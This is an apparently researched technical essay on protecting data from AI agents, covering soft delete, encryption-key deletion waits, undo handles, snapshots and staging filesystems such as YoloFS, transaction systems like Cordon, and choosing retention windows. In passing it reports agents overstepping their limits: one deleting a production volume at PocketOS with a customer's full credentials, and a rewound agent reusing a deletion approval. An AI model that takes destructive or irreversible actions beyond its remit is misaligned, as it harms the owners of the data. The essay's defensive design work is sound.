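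Iaso suspects that delete markers are an internal detail of S3's database that leaked into its public interface, and prefers a dedicated restore request. Iaso works for an S3 competitor, but the preference makes sense for agents because a model is less likely to misuse a tool called restore_object than one that restores an object by deleting its delete marker.

### Trash, soft deletion and lazy deletion at Google

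Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, reports a study of 19 data recoveries. The most common losses that users noticed came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. Google uses three mechanisms against unwanted deletion, each under the control of different people:

- The trash folder belongs to the user, who can open it and take things out. It is the main defence against the user's own mistakes.
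- Soft deletion belongs to the application. When a user empties the trash, the application hides the data, but authorized support staff can still restore it. This is the main defence against mistakes by developers and a second defence against mistakes by users. It also helps people whose accounts were hijacked, since hijackers often delete the owner's data.
- Lazy deletion belongs to the storage system underneath. The application loses access to the data immediately, but the storage provider keeps it for up to a few weeks. It is the main defence against errors by the provider's own developers and a second defence against errors by its customers' developers.

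Which of these mechanisms protects against an agent depends on the agent's credentials. An agent that tidies a mailbox with the user's permissions can empty the trash, so only the two lower mechanisms help. A coding agent is more like a developer. Google found that the worst sudden deletions came from developers changing deletion code, especially bulk data-processing jobs, without knowing the existing codebase. A coding agent in an unfamiliar project is often in that position, and a bulk job it writes may delete rows directly, bypassing the application's soft delete. The protection has to sit at least one level below anything the agent can reach. At PocketOS the agent had the customer's full authority, so only Railway could have provided that level.

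Neither replication nor revision history is a reliable substitute for soft delete. A replicated system copies a mistaken deletion to every replica, usually before anyone can stop it. Revision history often helps with corrupted data, but some implementations erase an item's history along with the item. A designer should delete a test item and check that its history survives.

### Destroying the encryption key

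Destroying an encryption key also effectively deletes the data encrypted with it, because every copy becomes permanently unreadable, wherever it is stored. A single request can therefore destroy a large amount of data, along with any backups that use the same key.

The large cloud providers do not allow immediate destruction of encryption keys in most cases. In AWS's Key Management Service, a customer must schedule a key's deletion and wait for it to take effect (AWS). During the wait, nobody can use the key to encrypt or decrypt, and anyone with permission can cancel the deletion. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes a similar process. AWS's separate key service for payments has different limits.

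| Key service | Default wait | Permitted wait |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 30 days | 7 to 30 days |
| AWS Payment Cryptography | 7 days | 3 to 180 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 30 days | 1 to 120 days (no minimum for import-only keys) |

Google Cloud lets customers set the wait before deletion only when they create a key (Google Cloud's *Key version states*). An agent therefore can't shorten the wait for an existing key, though it could create a new key with a short wait. An organisation can prevent that by enforcing a minimum wait.

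The wait helps only if someone notices the problem before it ends, and the symptoms can come late. Many AWS services encrypt data with a data key and use the main key only to unlock the data key. A service that has already unlocked its data key can keep working until it needs the main key again. If that happens after the wait has ended, the data is lost. AWS doesn't record what each key has encrypted, so an agent or an approver can't look up what would be lost. AWS suggests setting an alarm for any attempt to use a key awaiting deletion.

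Google Cloud recommends disabling a key before destroying it and watching the logs for failures. If a process runs once a quarter, the key should stay disabled until that process has run successfully, which can take longer than the default 30-day wait before destruction. A key can stay disabled indefinitely, so disabling is the better operation to give an agent, although it can still cause an outage. Google Cloud also warns that destroying a key sometimes causes the resources it encrypts to be deleted.

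### The interface to give an agent

An agent's delete tool should return a handle for undoing the deletion and the deadline for using it. The agent may also have an undelete tool. It should have no purge tool and no credential that permits a purge.

Google's *Soft delete* standard already covers much of two-step deletion. A delete request returns the item with its deletion time and purge time, whereas many APIs return an empty reply. In April 2026 Google added guidance for a separate operation, "expunge", which destroys an item immediately. Services that offer expunge must give it a separate permission, so an agent can be allowed to delete items without being allowed to expunge them.

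Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) suggest a more general form in *NaSh*, their design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language. Every API call would return an "undo context" containing the limits on undoing the call and the information needed to start undoing it. The developers of each service would write an undo routine for each operation. Some operations could be undone only for a limited time, some only without a refund, and some not at all. Gyawali and colleagues propose this for future APIs and have not built it.

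Undo contexts are most useful when one service calls others. Suppose an agent deletes an app, and the hosting service responds by deleting a storage volume that it can restore for 48 hours and releasing a web domain that it can recover for 24. The hosting service combines the two undo contexts with any limits of its own and returns a single one. If the separate deadlines are d₁ to dₙ, the combined deadline D is the earliest:

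D = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

The deadlines should be clock times, because a bare "24 hours" becomes misleading when the calls in a chain start at different moments. The agent's call might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete_app",
  "arguments": { "app_id": "app_204" }
}
```

And the response:

```json
{
  "status": "soft_deleted",
  "app": {
    "id": "app_204",
    "name": "bookings",
    "environment": "production"
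  },
  "delete_time": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
  "undo": {
    "tool": "undelete_app",
    "handle": "undo_51c9",
    "deadline": "2026-12-08T09:00:00Z",
    "parts": {
      "volume": "2026-12-09T09:00:00Z",
      "domain": "2026-12-08T09:00:00Z"
    },
    "not_restored": ["cancellation_fee"]
  }
}
```

The separate deadlines under "parts" go beyond what Gyawali and colleagues describe. Without them, someone who arrives after 30 hours would see an expired deadline and might give up on a volume that is still recoverable. The "soft_deleted" status would have helped the Railway customer who kept deleting volumes already in their 48-hour hold. The "environment" field gives the agent a chance to notice that it has deleted something in production and undo the deletion.

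Agents often miss such things, so the response should also go to a log or notification that the owner can read. If the handle exists only in the agent's conversation, it may be lost when the session ends. The owner must be able to use it without the agent.

It is less clear whether the agent should be able to undelete. It could fix its own mistakes within seconds, but it could also restore something a person deleted on purpose, such as a former customer's personal details. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent undo only its own deletions.

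Microsoft's *Enable Soft Delete in Azure SQL* (2026), written partly for databases exposed to AI agents, takes the stricter option. In its example, an application's account can read, add and update rows in a table of to-do items but has no permission to delete them. To delete an item, the application calls a stored procedure, a small program inside the database, which sets the row's IsDeleted field to 1. A security rule then hides the row from the application's account, though administrators can still see it. The account cannot set the field back to 0, because its update finds no matching row.

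Because the database enforces the rule, the account can't get around it by rewording a query. But the account can still update visible rows, so an agent using it could replace the text of every to-do item with nonsense, and soft delete would not help recover the original text.

The rule also has to apply to every other way of deleting the data, unlike Railway's original undo, which did not cover the API. An assessor should list every way to delete an item, including the web interface, API, command-line tool, direct database access and bulk jobs, and test each one.

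Deleting a whole Tigris bucket is permanent if the bucket doesn't have soft deletion turned on, according to Iaso. The agent's tool should check that setting before sending the request and refuse to continue if it is off, because by the time a response comes back without an undo handle, the bucket has already been permanently deleted.

The tool should also take the identifiers of specific items. Google advises against letting users delete everything that matches a filter in most APIs, since they can easily lose a lot of data that way. A soft delete makes such a mistake recoverable, but someone still has to work out which of ten thousand items to restore.

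### What soft delete costs

Tombstones slow down reads because Cassandra may have to scan many of them to find the live rows. In the configuration that AxonOps documents, Cassandra logs a warning when a query scans 1,000 tombstones and makes the query fail at 100,000. An agent that repeatedly creates and deletes temporary records could reach that limit without doing anything that looks destructive.

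In an ordinary database, the marked rows stay in the same tables as the live ones. *Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) lists larger backups and heavier indexes, the lookup structures that make queries fast, as drawbacks. Alex B's *The challenges of soft delete* describes APIs that worked badly with Terraform, a tool that sets up infrastructure from configuration files. Terraform deleted and recreated records on every run, which over time left millions of soft-deleted rows.

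Forgotten filters can do more harm than slow queries, because deleted data reappears if even one query fails to exclude marked rows. In *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos*, an engineer at a ticketing company recounts how a change involving soft deletes let the company sell the same concert seats to any number of buyers. Some programming libraries add the filter automatically, but not for a person or agent that queries the database directly. A rule inside the database, like Microsoft's, is more reliable.

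Soft delete also weakens foreign keys, the rules that keep related records consistent. A database with a foreign key from invoices to customers blocks the deletion of a customer who still has invoices. A soft delete only updates a field in the customer's row, so it doesn't trigger that check. The customer disappears from view while the invoices stay active. The designer has to decide whether deleting a customer also soft-deletes the invoices. If it does, restoring the customer should restore only the invoices deleted with the customer, not those deleted earlier.

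Reserving a deleted item's name and freeing it both cause problems. Under Google's standard, a soft-deleted item keeps its identifier, so an agent that deletes a database and tries to recreate it under the same identifier gets an error. If the service frees the name instead, someone may have taken it before the original is restored. thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* also raises this conflict. Restoring the item under a new name avoids the conflict, but references to the old name then need updating.

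Soft-deleted data can also still count against a storage quota. This matters more with agents than with people, because an agent told to free up a full disk may delete some files, see that the disk is still full, and delete more. The tool's response should include when the space will become available.

### Is it worth it?

Brandur Leach, a software engineer who has worked at Heroku and Stripe, argues in *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* that all the effort of soft deletion provides an undo that almost nobody uses. Leach objects to the common design in which each table has a deleted_at column. All three of Leach's employers used this design, but in more than ten years Leach knew of no case in which anyone had restored something with it. A former Stripe colleague later wrote to Leach with a correction, saying that staff had occasionally undeleted customer records, but the company discouraged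 it.

Leach says that restoring soft-deleted records goes unused because deletion has side effects. Deleting an app may also shut down servers, remove files from other storage and notify outside services, and clearing the deleted_at field reverses none of that. A few times at Heroku, an important customer deleted an app by accident. The engineers could in theory have restored it, but nobody had ever tried and they didn't want to experiment in an emergency, so they created a new app and helped the customer copy the settings and data from the deleted one.

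The purge was also hard to maintain. Leach wrote a query that had to remove expired rows from 30 related tables in one operation. If a developer added a table and forgot to include it, the query could start failing a year later, when the first affected rows expired.

*Auditing deletes with Ecto* agrees that recovery is rare and often impossible after a while, but recommends giving users a good way to undo deletions. CodePen, a site where people write and share web code, soft-deletes everything and considers the extra work generally worth it. Its users can restore their own work from a Deleted Items page. Alex B has seen restores happen but estimates that nobody will ever read 99% of the retained records.

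These accounts come from a few engineers and mostly concern people deleting things through finished products. Agents may delete the wrong thing more often, and a retained record can be worth keeping even if nobody ever uses it. The Heroku story also supports keeping the data, since the customer's new app was built from the deleted one. The mistake was assuming that changing one field would restore a working app. A team that gives an agent an undelete tool has to write code to reverse each side effect of the deletion, or tell users that only the data will come back.

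Leach proposes a compromise that suits agents fairly well. Before deleting a row, the database copies its contents into a separate table of deleted records. Ordinary queries then need no filter, foreign keys work again, and purging old records takes one short command, but restoring a row takes more manual work. Alex B prefers a version in which a trigger, a program that the database runs automatically, makes the copy before each deletion. The trigger can also record which parent row's deletion caused each related row to be deleted. On one of Alex B's projects, custom restore code had always been buggy, so the team removed it and sent restored records through the same API that creates new ones, which applies the current validation rules to old data too.

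The trigger is useful when an agent has direct database access because it runs no matter which program sends the delete command. The trigger's function should run with the function owner's rights, so that the agent's account needs no access to the table of deleted records. The account must also be unable to disable the trigger, drop the table or use TRUNCATE, which empties a table in PostgreSQL without running the triggers for individual deletions.

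## Protecting overwritten data with staging and snapshots

Overwritten data was the most common damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Soft delete does not help with overwrites, so an agent's tools need a second kind of protection.

A snapshot saves the old state before the agent changes the real data. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real data until someone commits or discards them.

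### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

A snapshot saves the state of data at one moment so that someone can restore it later. Copying everything before each agent session would be slow and would soon fill the disk, so many systems use copy-on-write, which stores only the differences. Suppose a file occupies three disk blocks, A, B and C, and an index lists where they are.

1. To take a snapshot, the system saves a second copy of the index. Both copies point to the same three blocks, so this takes almost no time or space.
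2. The agent overwrites the middle of the file. The system writes the new contents, B′, to a free part of the disk and leaves B where it was.
3. The live index now points to A, B′ and C, while the snapshot's index still points to A, B and C.
4. To restore the snapshot, the system points the live index back to B. It can then reuse the space that B′ occupied.
5. If the agent's change was fine, someone can delete the snapshot instead of restoring it. The live index still points to B′, so no index needs B any more, and the system can reuse its space.

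Storage use grows with the amount of data that changes after the snapshot. If an agent rewrites all of a 200 GB database, the disk ends up holding nearly 400 GB. Restoring from an hourly snapshot can also lose up to an hour of work. A harness can avoid that by taking a snapshot just before the agent starts.

Zhong and colleagues argue that snapshots in the ZFS and Btrfs filesystems fit agents badly. A snapshot covers a part of the disk chosen in advance and doesn't separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, so rolling back the whole filesystem may discard the user's own work from the same period. Users also have to move existing data to one of these filesystems before they can take snapshots of it.

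### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

The main advantage of staging is that the real files stay as they were until someone accepts the agent's changes. With snapshots, the agent changes the real files immediately, so a mistake stays in effect until someone notices it. The drawback of staging is that good work also has to wait, since only the agent sees its changes before the commit.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem. Each command the agent runs sees YoloFS as the entire disk, so it makes no difference whether a change comes from an editing tool, a shell command or a script buried in a dependency. YoloFS keeps three structures:

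- The file store holds the contents of every file the agent has created or changed. The files have numbers instead of names and lie in one flat directory.
- The override tree records what the agent should see at each path it has affected. That can be a numbered file in the store, a file somewhere on the real disk, or nothing.
- The journal lists every change to the override tree in order, along with what each path pointed to before.

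Suppose an agent opens config.json to edit it. YoloFS copies the file into the store as file 1, points the path to file 1 and adds a line to the journal. Further edits go straight to file 1. If the agent then deletes notes.txt, YoloFS marks that path as empty, and the real file stays on the disk. If the agent renames a folder, YoloFS points the new path to the real folder under its old name, so it doesn't need to copy the folder, whatever its size. (OverlayFS, the staging filesystem built into Linux, copies a file's full contents when a program renames it.) For any path without an override, the agent reads the real file.

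When the agent finishes, the user sees a list of the files it added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, abort the session or leave everything staged for later. A commit moves the staged files to their real locations and carries out the deletions. An abort empties all three structures.

YoloFS does not let the agent commit or abort its own changes. It refuses any such request that comes from inside the agent's view of the disk. Without this rule, an agent that considered its work finished could make its own mistake final.

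YoloFS also lets the agent return to an earlier state during a session. After each command, it adds a snapshot marker to the journal and increments a generation counter. It labels each staged file with the generation in which the file was created. If the agent writes to a file from an earlier generation, YoloFS puts the new version in a new numbered file and keeps the old one, a form of whole-file copy-on-write. To return to a marker, YoloFS replays the relevant part of the journal and installs the resulting override tree.

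Reverting to an earlier state adds another marker to the journal and erases nothing, so the agent can return to a state it abandoned too hastily, and the user can still see what went wrong. A ZFS rollback, by contrast, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including evidence of the mistake.

Staging can't keep an agent from reading a secret, so YoloFS pauses any program that tries to read a protected file, shows the user the path and waits for an answer. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the request. YoloFS covers only files, so it couldn't have intercepted the volumeDelete request at PocketOS, which went over the network. It might, however, have asked the user before the agent opened the file containing the token.

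### What the YoloFS tests found

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command does hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deletes the documentation. In another, a program that supposedly checks code style deletes source files, and the agent can't read the program's code to discover this. After each command, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a summary of the changed files but no hint to look for damage.

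In eight of the 11 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and went back to the previous snapshot. In the other three, it accepted the changes. A deployment script had copied the source folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. An installer had replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool had reset two configuration files. All these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other.

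Nobody reviewed anything in this experiment, so it doesn't show that users would have caught the three cases. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code each. Two missing files stand out in a project that size, but both the agent and the user would find them much harder to spot after a real build that changes thousands of files.

A second experiment used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving or deleting a file. A program simulated the user and chose "don't ask again" whenever that option was available.

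| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over plain Claude Code came from work inside the project folder, where interactions fell from 0.8 per task to zero. Outside the folder they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex did equally well by letting the agent write freely within the project, but it doesn't hold those writes for review. The YoloFS count includes only requests that interrupt the agent, not the final review, which also takes time.

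YoloFS slows file operations only slightly. Its speed reading and writing a 1 GB file was within 2% of that of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. The file was already in the store, so these figures exclude the initial copy that YoloFS makes when an agent first edits a large file. In a longer test on the Linux source code, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Reviewers won't check that many files one by one, so for work like this the summary matters more than the speed.

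### The undo features that coding agents already have

Most people run coding agents without a special filesystem and depend on the product's built-in undo feature. The simplest kind is an undo log. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves a file's old contents each time one of its own tools changes the file, and an undo command restores them. The log keeps only the 50 most recent operations and can't record changes made by shell commands.

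OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow Git repository, stored outside the project and sharing no history with the user's own repository. At each step that modifies files, OpenDev saves a snapshot of the whole project there. The snapshots include changes made by shell commands, and the agent's ordinary Git commands don't affect them. But the snapshots omit every file that the project tells Git to ignore. These often include password files, large data files and local databases, which may be the hardest to replace.

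Products differ a good deal in what they save. In the table, the information on Hermes and Cline comes from *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), that on Claude Code from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and that on the research system AgentRewind from *AgentRewind* (2026).

| System | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev, undo log | Old contents before each edit by its own tools | Shell commands; anything older than 50 operations |
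| OpenDev, shadow Git | Project files at each step that modifies them | Ignored files; old states, after a seven-day clean-up |
| Hermes | Project files before edits and before commands it recognises as destructive, if the user turns this on | Files over 10 MB; by default, all but the last 20 checkpoints per project |
| Cline | All files in the workspace, including those Git does not track | Files outside the workspace; running programs |
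| Claude Code | Edits by its own file tools | Files that only shell commands changed; most edits by subagents |
| AgentRewind | Files in the workspace | Git history at the top level of the workspace; empty folders; most file permissions |

Rewinding a Claude Code session won't restore a file that the agent emptied with a shell command if the agent had never edited that file with its own tools. According to the handbook, the feature "is not a backup". Hermes has a different weakness because it has to detect a destructive command before the command runs, and many commands can destroy a file.

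Saving files may also not be enough if the task's state is in a database. *Returning to Development States* (2026) reports an experiment in which new agents took over a half-finished task that depended on a warehouse database. Agents failed in all five runs when they started from a Git record of the code changes, but succeeded in four of five when they started from a snapshot of the whole machine, including the database. On a different task without a database, the Git record was enough in all four runs, and agents restored from full snapshots often ran out of budget. Designers should therefore find out where a task's state is stored before choosing what to save.

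### Cordon: one commit for several tools

An agent may edit files, run commands and send messages in a single task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these actions as one transaction, which commits or aborts as a whole.

Cordon intercepts each tool call. File changes go to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as the real workspace. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox, a form of send queue. Cordon also records which results led to which actions. If an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and drafts a message from the summary, Cordon links the message to the log. Before committing anything, it checks the entire chain against a set of rules, then either moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages, or discards both.

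The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a harmful step such as deleting many files at once or changing a sensitive configuration file. An ordinary agent completed the harmful step in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45, but the workflows contained the kinds of violation that its rules cover. An agent that replaces good text with bad text might break no rule, and Cordon would then presumably commit the change without anyone reviewing it, whereas YoloFS leaves every commit to the user.

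The rollback results are more informative about recovery. In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon undid the bad step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore and reset commands took 11 to 12 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any trial. When a command that removes untracked files was added, the task could continue in 12 of 15 trials. The three remaining failures came from a task in which the agent had changed file permissions that Git does not restore.

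Cordon does much of its bookkeeping in advance, so the 4 milliseconds don't include all the time it adds. The failed step, rollback and check together took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. Both are short compared with the wait for a language model. On the 45 workflows, the mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the user approved everything.

Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it completed 100% either way.

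Cordon's guarantees cover only tools whose effects it can observe. It either blocks a tool with unknown effects or records that the call went outside its protection. The prototype also copies the working folder before running a command, so it starts slowly on large projects.

### Giving the agent a branch of the database

A database branch is a writable copy that shares its unchanged data with the original. An agent can rewrite every row in its branch while customers keep using the live database. Someone then compares the two and merges or discards the branch.

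*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build a database branch. Neon marks a position in the database's log of changes and shares all unchanged pages from that point. Xata applies copy-on-write to disk blocks underneath an ordinary PostgreSQL database. Dolt stores tables in a tree that lets branches share identical parts, which also makes the branches easy to compare and merge.

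In the tests, fast branching and fast queries were hard to combine. Neon added almost no delay to queries but was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system tested handled the full set of workloads at scale.

Those workloads are far more demanding than delayed finality. In one experiment in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an agent searched through 1,000 possible steps, each needing its own version of the database. Neon completed 3% of them before it reached its limit on simultaneous branches, and a PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt completed 17% in two hours. Reviewing an agent's work requires only one branch per task. Newer systems may remove the limit anyway. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a test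 in which 1,000 agents each made a branch at the same time, and branching added negligible overhead compared with the queries.

Merging is the harder part for a live database. Ang and colleagues assumed nobody else was using the database during the agent's task. At a company like PocketOS, renters would keep making reservations while the agent worked in its branch. Replacing the live database with the branch would erase those reservations. If the product can't merge branches, the operator can have the agent write its changes as a script, test the script on the branch, and run it on the live database after review.

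### When someone else has edited the data since

The same danger arises whenever someone restores an old state. Suppose an agent damages a shared document at nine o'clock, and a colleague corrects a phone number in it at ten. If the owner then restores a snapshot from before nine, they undo the colleague's correction along with the damage.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

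- A whole-snapshot restore puts back the saved file regardless of what has happened since.
- A conditional restore first compares the current file with the version the agent left. If they differ, it refuses.
- A three-way merge tries to remove only the agent's edit.

The merge compares the file before the agent's edit (B), just after it (A) and now (C). Where C matches A, nobody has changed the passage since the agent's edit, so the merge restores B. Where A matches B, the agent changed nothing, so the merge keeps C. Where all three differ, someone has edited the same passage as the agent, so the merge leaves the decision to a person.

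The experiment tested each method in four situations on four versions of a file, making 48 observations. In 12 of these, the system could not save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit. The table below shows the results of the other 36. In every cell, the result was the same for all four versions of the file.

| Later edit by someone else | Whole snapshot | Conditional restore | Three-way merge |
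|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Refuses; keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit; keeps the later edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Refuses; keeps the later edit | Refuses; keeps the later edit |

A refusal leaves the agent's mistake in the file for someone to fix by hand, which is usually better than silently losing a colleague's work. Even a successful merge should be checked, because it compares text and not meaning. If a colleague has added up a column that included the agent's wrong figure, the merge will correct the figure but leave the total wrong.

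Databases allow a conditional restore in a single command. Suppose an agent changed the price of booking 7 from 80 to 95:

```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET price = 80
WHERE id = 7 AND price = 95;
```

If someone has since changed the price to 90, the command matches no row and leaves the 90 in place. In Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, conditional updates like this restored the right value when nobody else had made a change or someone had edited a different row, and changed nothing when someone had edited the same row.

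Undoing the creation of a table was riskier because dropping the table also erased a row that someone had added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. A recovery test should also check that later work survives.

Git has a similar problem, in addition to losing the record of a pending merge. People often undo the agent's commit by moving the branch back by one commit. If a colleague has committed in the meantime, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on the disk. In both tests, checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

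These were small artificial files, and the edits happened one after another. A colleague could save a change between the check and the restore. The SQL command avoids that gap because it checks and writes in one operation, but a file needs a lock or something equivalent.

Staging has a similar problem, because the real file may change while the agent's version waits for review. Zhong and colleagues describe a commit procedure for YoloFS that installs the staged file at its path, and they leave conflicts between concurrent agents to other systems. A designer can have the tool record the real file's version when the agent first edits it and compare that with the version at commit. If the file has changed, the tool should offer a merge or refuse the commit. Such changes will be more common the longer the review takes.

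### When the agent goes back but the world does not

Many agent frameworks can also restore the agent itself to a checkpoint, including its conversation and its place in the task. The restored agent has no record of what it did after the checkpoint, but restoring it does not undo the emails it sent or the payments it made.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank. An agent transferred $500 with a random reference number, which the bank used to recognise repeated requests. A later step crashed, and the framework restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent made the payment again, but the language model generated a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Reference numbers work well with ordinary programs because they resend the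 same request when they retry, whereas a language model writes the request again from scratch.

Saving checkpoints at a different moment doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. When the action came first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows because the restored agent had no record of the action. When the checkpoint came first, recovery went wrong in 93 because the agent had recorded an action that never took place.

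The record of outside actions has to survive the rollback. The harness can generate the reference number and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a retry carries the same number. Zheng and colleagues propose a fuller log. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the system would give the agent the recorded result without contacting the service. If the amount or the recipient had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new line of work. They had not built this, and the small model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes up the idea, tests five frameworks, and supplies a repair of this kind.

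An outbox avoids much of the trouble because an unsent message can be discarded with the rest of the agent's work. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a released message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The agent also needs to know that someone has rolled it back. It may repeat its mistake if it forgets everything, but remembering everything may lead it to rely on a file that no longer exists. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, keep a separate memory that survives the rollback. It records what the agent learned and why the attempt failed, and marks anything observed after an undone action for rechecking.

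Rolling back an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. In another scenario from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service checked only that the token was genuine, and both failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens. That list has to be stored where the agent's rollback can't change it, and an approval to delete should name the item it covers.

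## Choosing how long deleted data is kept

Soft-deleted files, old versions and snapshots all take up space, so a system has to purge them eventually. If the retention window is short, the system may purge data before anyone notices a mistake. A longer window increases storage costs and may mean keeping personal data that the organisation has a duty to erase.

### Windows in use

Railway's 48-hour window is relatively short. Gmail users can recover messages from the trash for 30 days, and Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays for soft deletion. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash for computer-vision projects, though users can empty it at any time.

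Azure Key Vault, which stores encryption keys, passwords and certificates, keeps deleted items for 90 days by default. Microsoft chose that default to give people time to notice an accidental deletion. Even 90 days can be slightly too short for a key that only a quarterly job uses, because a quarter can last 92 days.

A retention window protects data better if nobody can shorten it after a deletion. Key Vault fixes the length when the customer creates the vault. Google's object storage lets customers change the length, but Google says the change applies only to later deletions. A designer can get the same effect elsewhere by writing a purge date on each item when it's deleted. An agent could still turn the window off before deleting anything, so it shouldn't have access to the setting.

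### How late people discover a loss

Google says that the majority of account hijackings and data-integrity problems come to light within 60 days, and that the case for a longer window may therefore not be strong. But Google doesn't publish the distribution, so the majority could be 51% or 99%. Its products also have many users who complain when their mail disappears, whereas a table that one analyst opens every quarter could be empty for weeks before anyone noticed.

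Among the 19 data recoveries Google studied, the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software's release. A retention window may save only part of the data in such cases, because each item has its own purge date. Suppose an agent writes a clean-up job that wrongly deletes ten customer records a day from 1 March, and someone notices on 15 April. With a 30-day window, about 300 records are still recoverable, but the 150 deleted in the first half of March are gone.

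There is less evidence about agents. Most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed the harm immediately, but the reports can't include losses that users hadn't noticed.

An organisation can also try to discover losses sooner. Gmail runs programs called validators that check stored data for inconsistencies, most of them daily, and its developers expect to hear of a damaging bug within 24 hours. The validators use a significant share of Gmail's computing resources, and Google doubts that most small teams could support a full system. A small team could still count the rows in each table every night and send an alert when a count drops sharply, which would catch deletions but miss most overwrites.

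### A model of the trade-off

Suppose people and agents delete r gigabytes of data each day. If the system keeps all of it for T days, it holds r·T gigabytes from day T onward. At a storage price of c dollars per gigabyte per day, this costs c·r·T dollars a day.

*Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) gives Google Cloud customers the same formula. In its example, a customer deletes 100,000 GB over a month, and keeping that data for 7 days costs about $460. If the customer stores 1,000,000 GB in total, soft delete adds 2.3% to the storage bill.

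Overwritten data also counts towards r, because the system has to keep the old version. An agent that rewrites a 1 GB file every ten minutes adds 144 GB of old versions a day without deleting anything.

The other part of the model is the expected loss. Suppose there are q wrongful deletions a day, and each costs L dollars if it becomes permanent. S(T) is the share of them that nobody has discovered after T days. The total daily cost is then

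C(T) = c·r·T + q·L·S(T)

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. The share S(T) falls at the rate f(T), the density of discovery times, which is roughly the share of mistakes that people discover on day T. Setting the derivative of C(T) to zero gives

c·r = q·L·f(T)

The left side is the cost of making the window one day longer, and the right side is the value of being able to undo the mistakes people would discover on that day. Lengthening the window is worthwhile until the two sides are equal. If the left side is larger at T = 0, the cheapest choice is to have no window. Mistakes that nobody ever discovers don't affect the answer, since no window helps with them.

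The equation has at most one solution if discoveries become steadily rarer, but it can have several if they bunch together. For example, if staff open a set of accounts only at the end of the month, a 25-day window incurs most of a month's storage costs and may expire just before anyone looks. When there are several solutions, some are worse than slightly shorter or longer windows, so it is safer to calculate C(T) for a range of windows and compare the results.

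### A worked example

Suppose that wrongful deletions come in two kinds. People discover 90% of them after one day on average, because something stops working. The other 10% affect data that people rarely use, and take 30 days on average to discover. If both discovery times follow an exponential distribution, then

S(T) = 0.9·e^(−T) + 0.1·e^(−T/30)

| Window | Wrongful deletions still undiscovered |
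|---|---|
| 2 days | 21.5% |
| 7 days | 8.0% |
| 30 days | 3.7% |
| 60 days | 1.4% |
| 90 days | 0.5% |

The 90% and the two averages are invented for illustration, and an organisation should replace them with figures from its own incident records. The mean discovery time in the example is 3.9 days, but a four-day window would miss more than 10% of the mistakes, so the average is a poor guide to how long to keep deleted data. After a week, nearly all the undiscovered mistakes are the slow kind, and protecting against more of them means storing deleted data for weeks longer.

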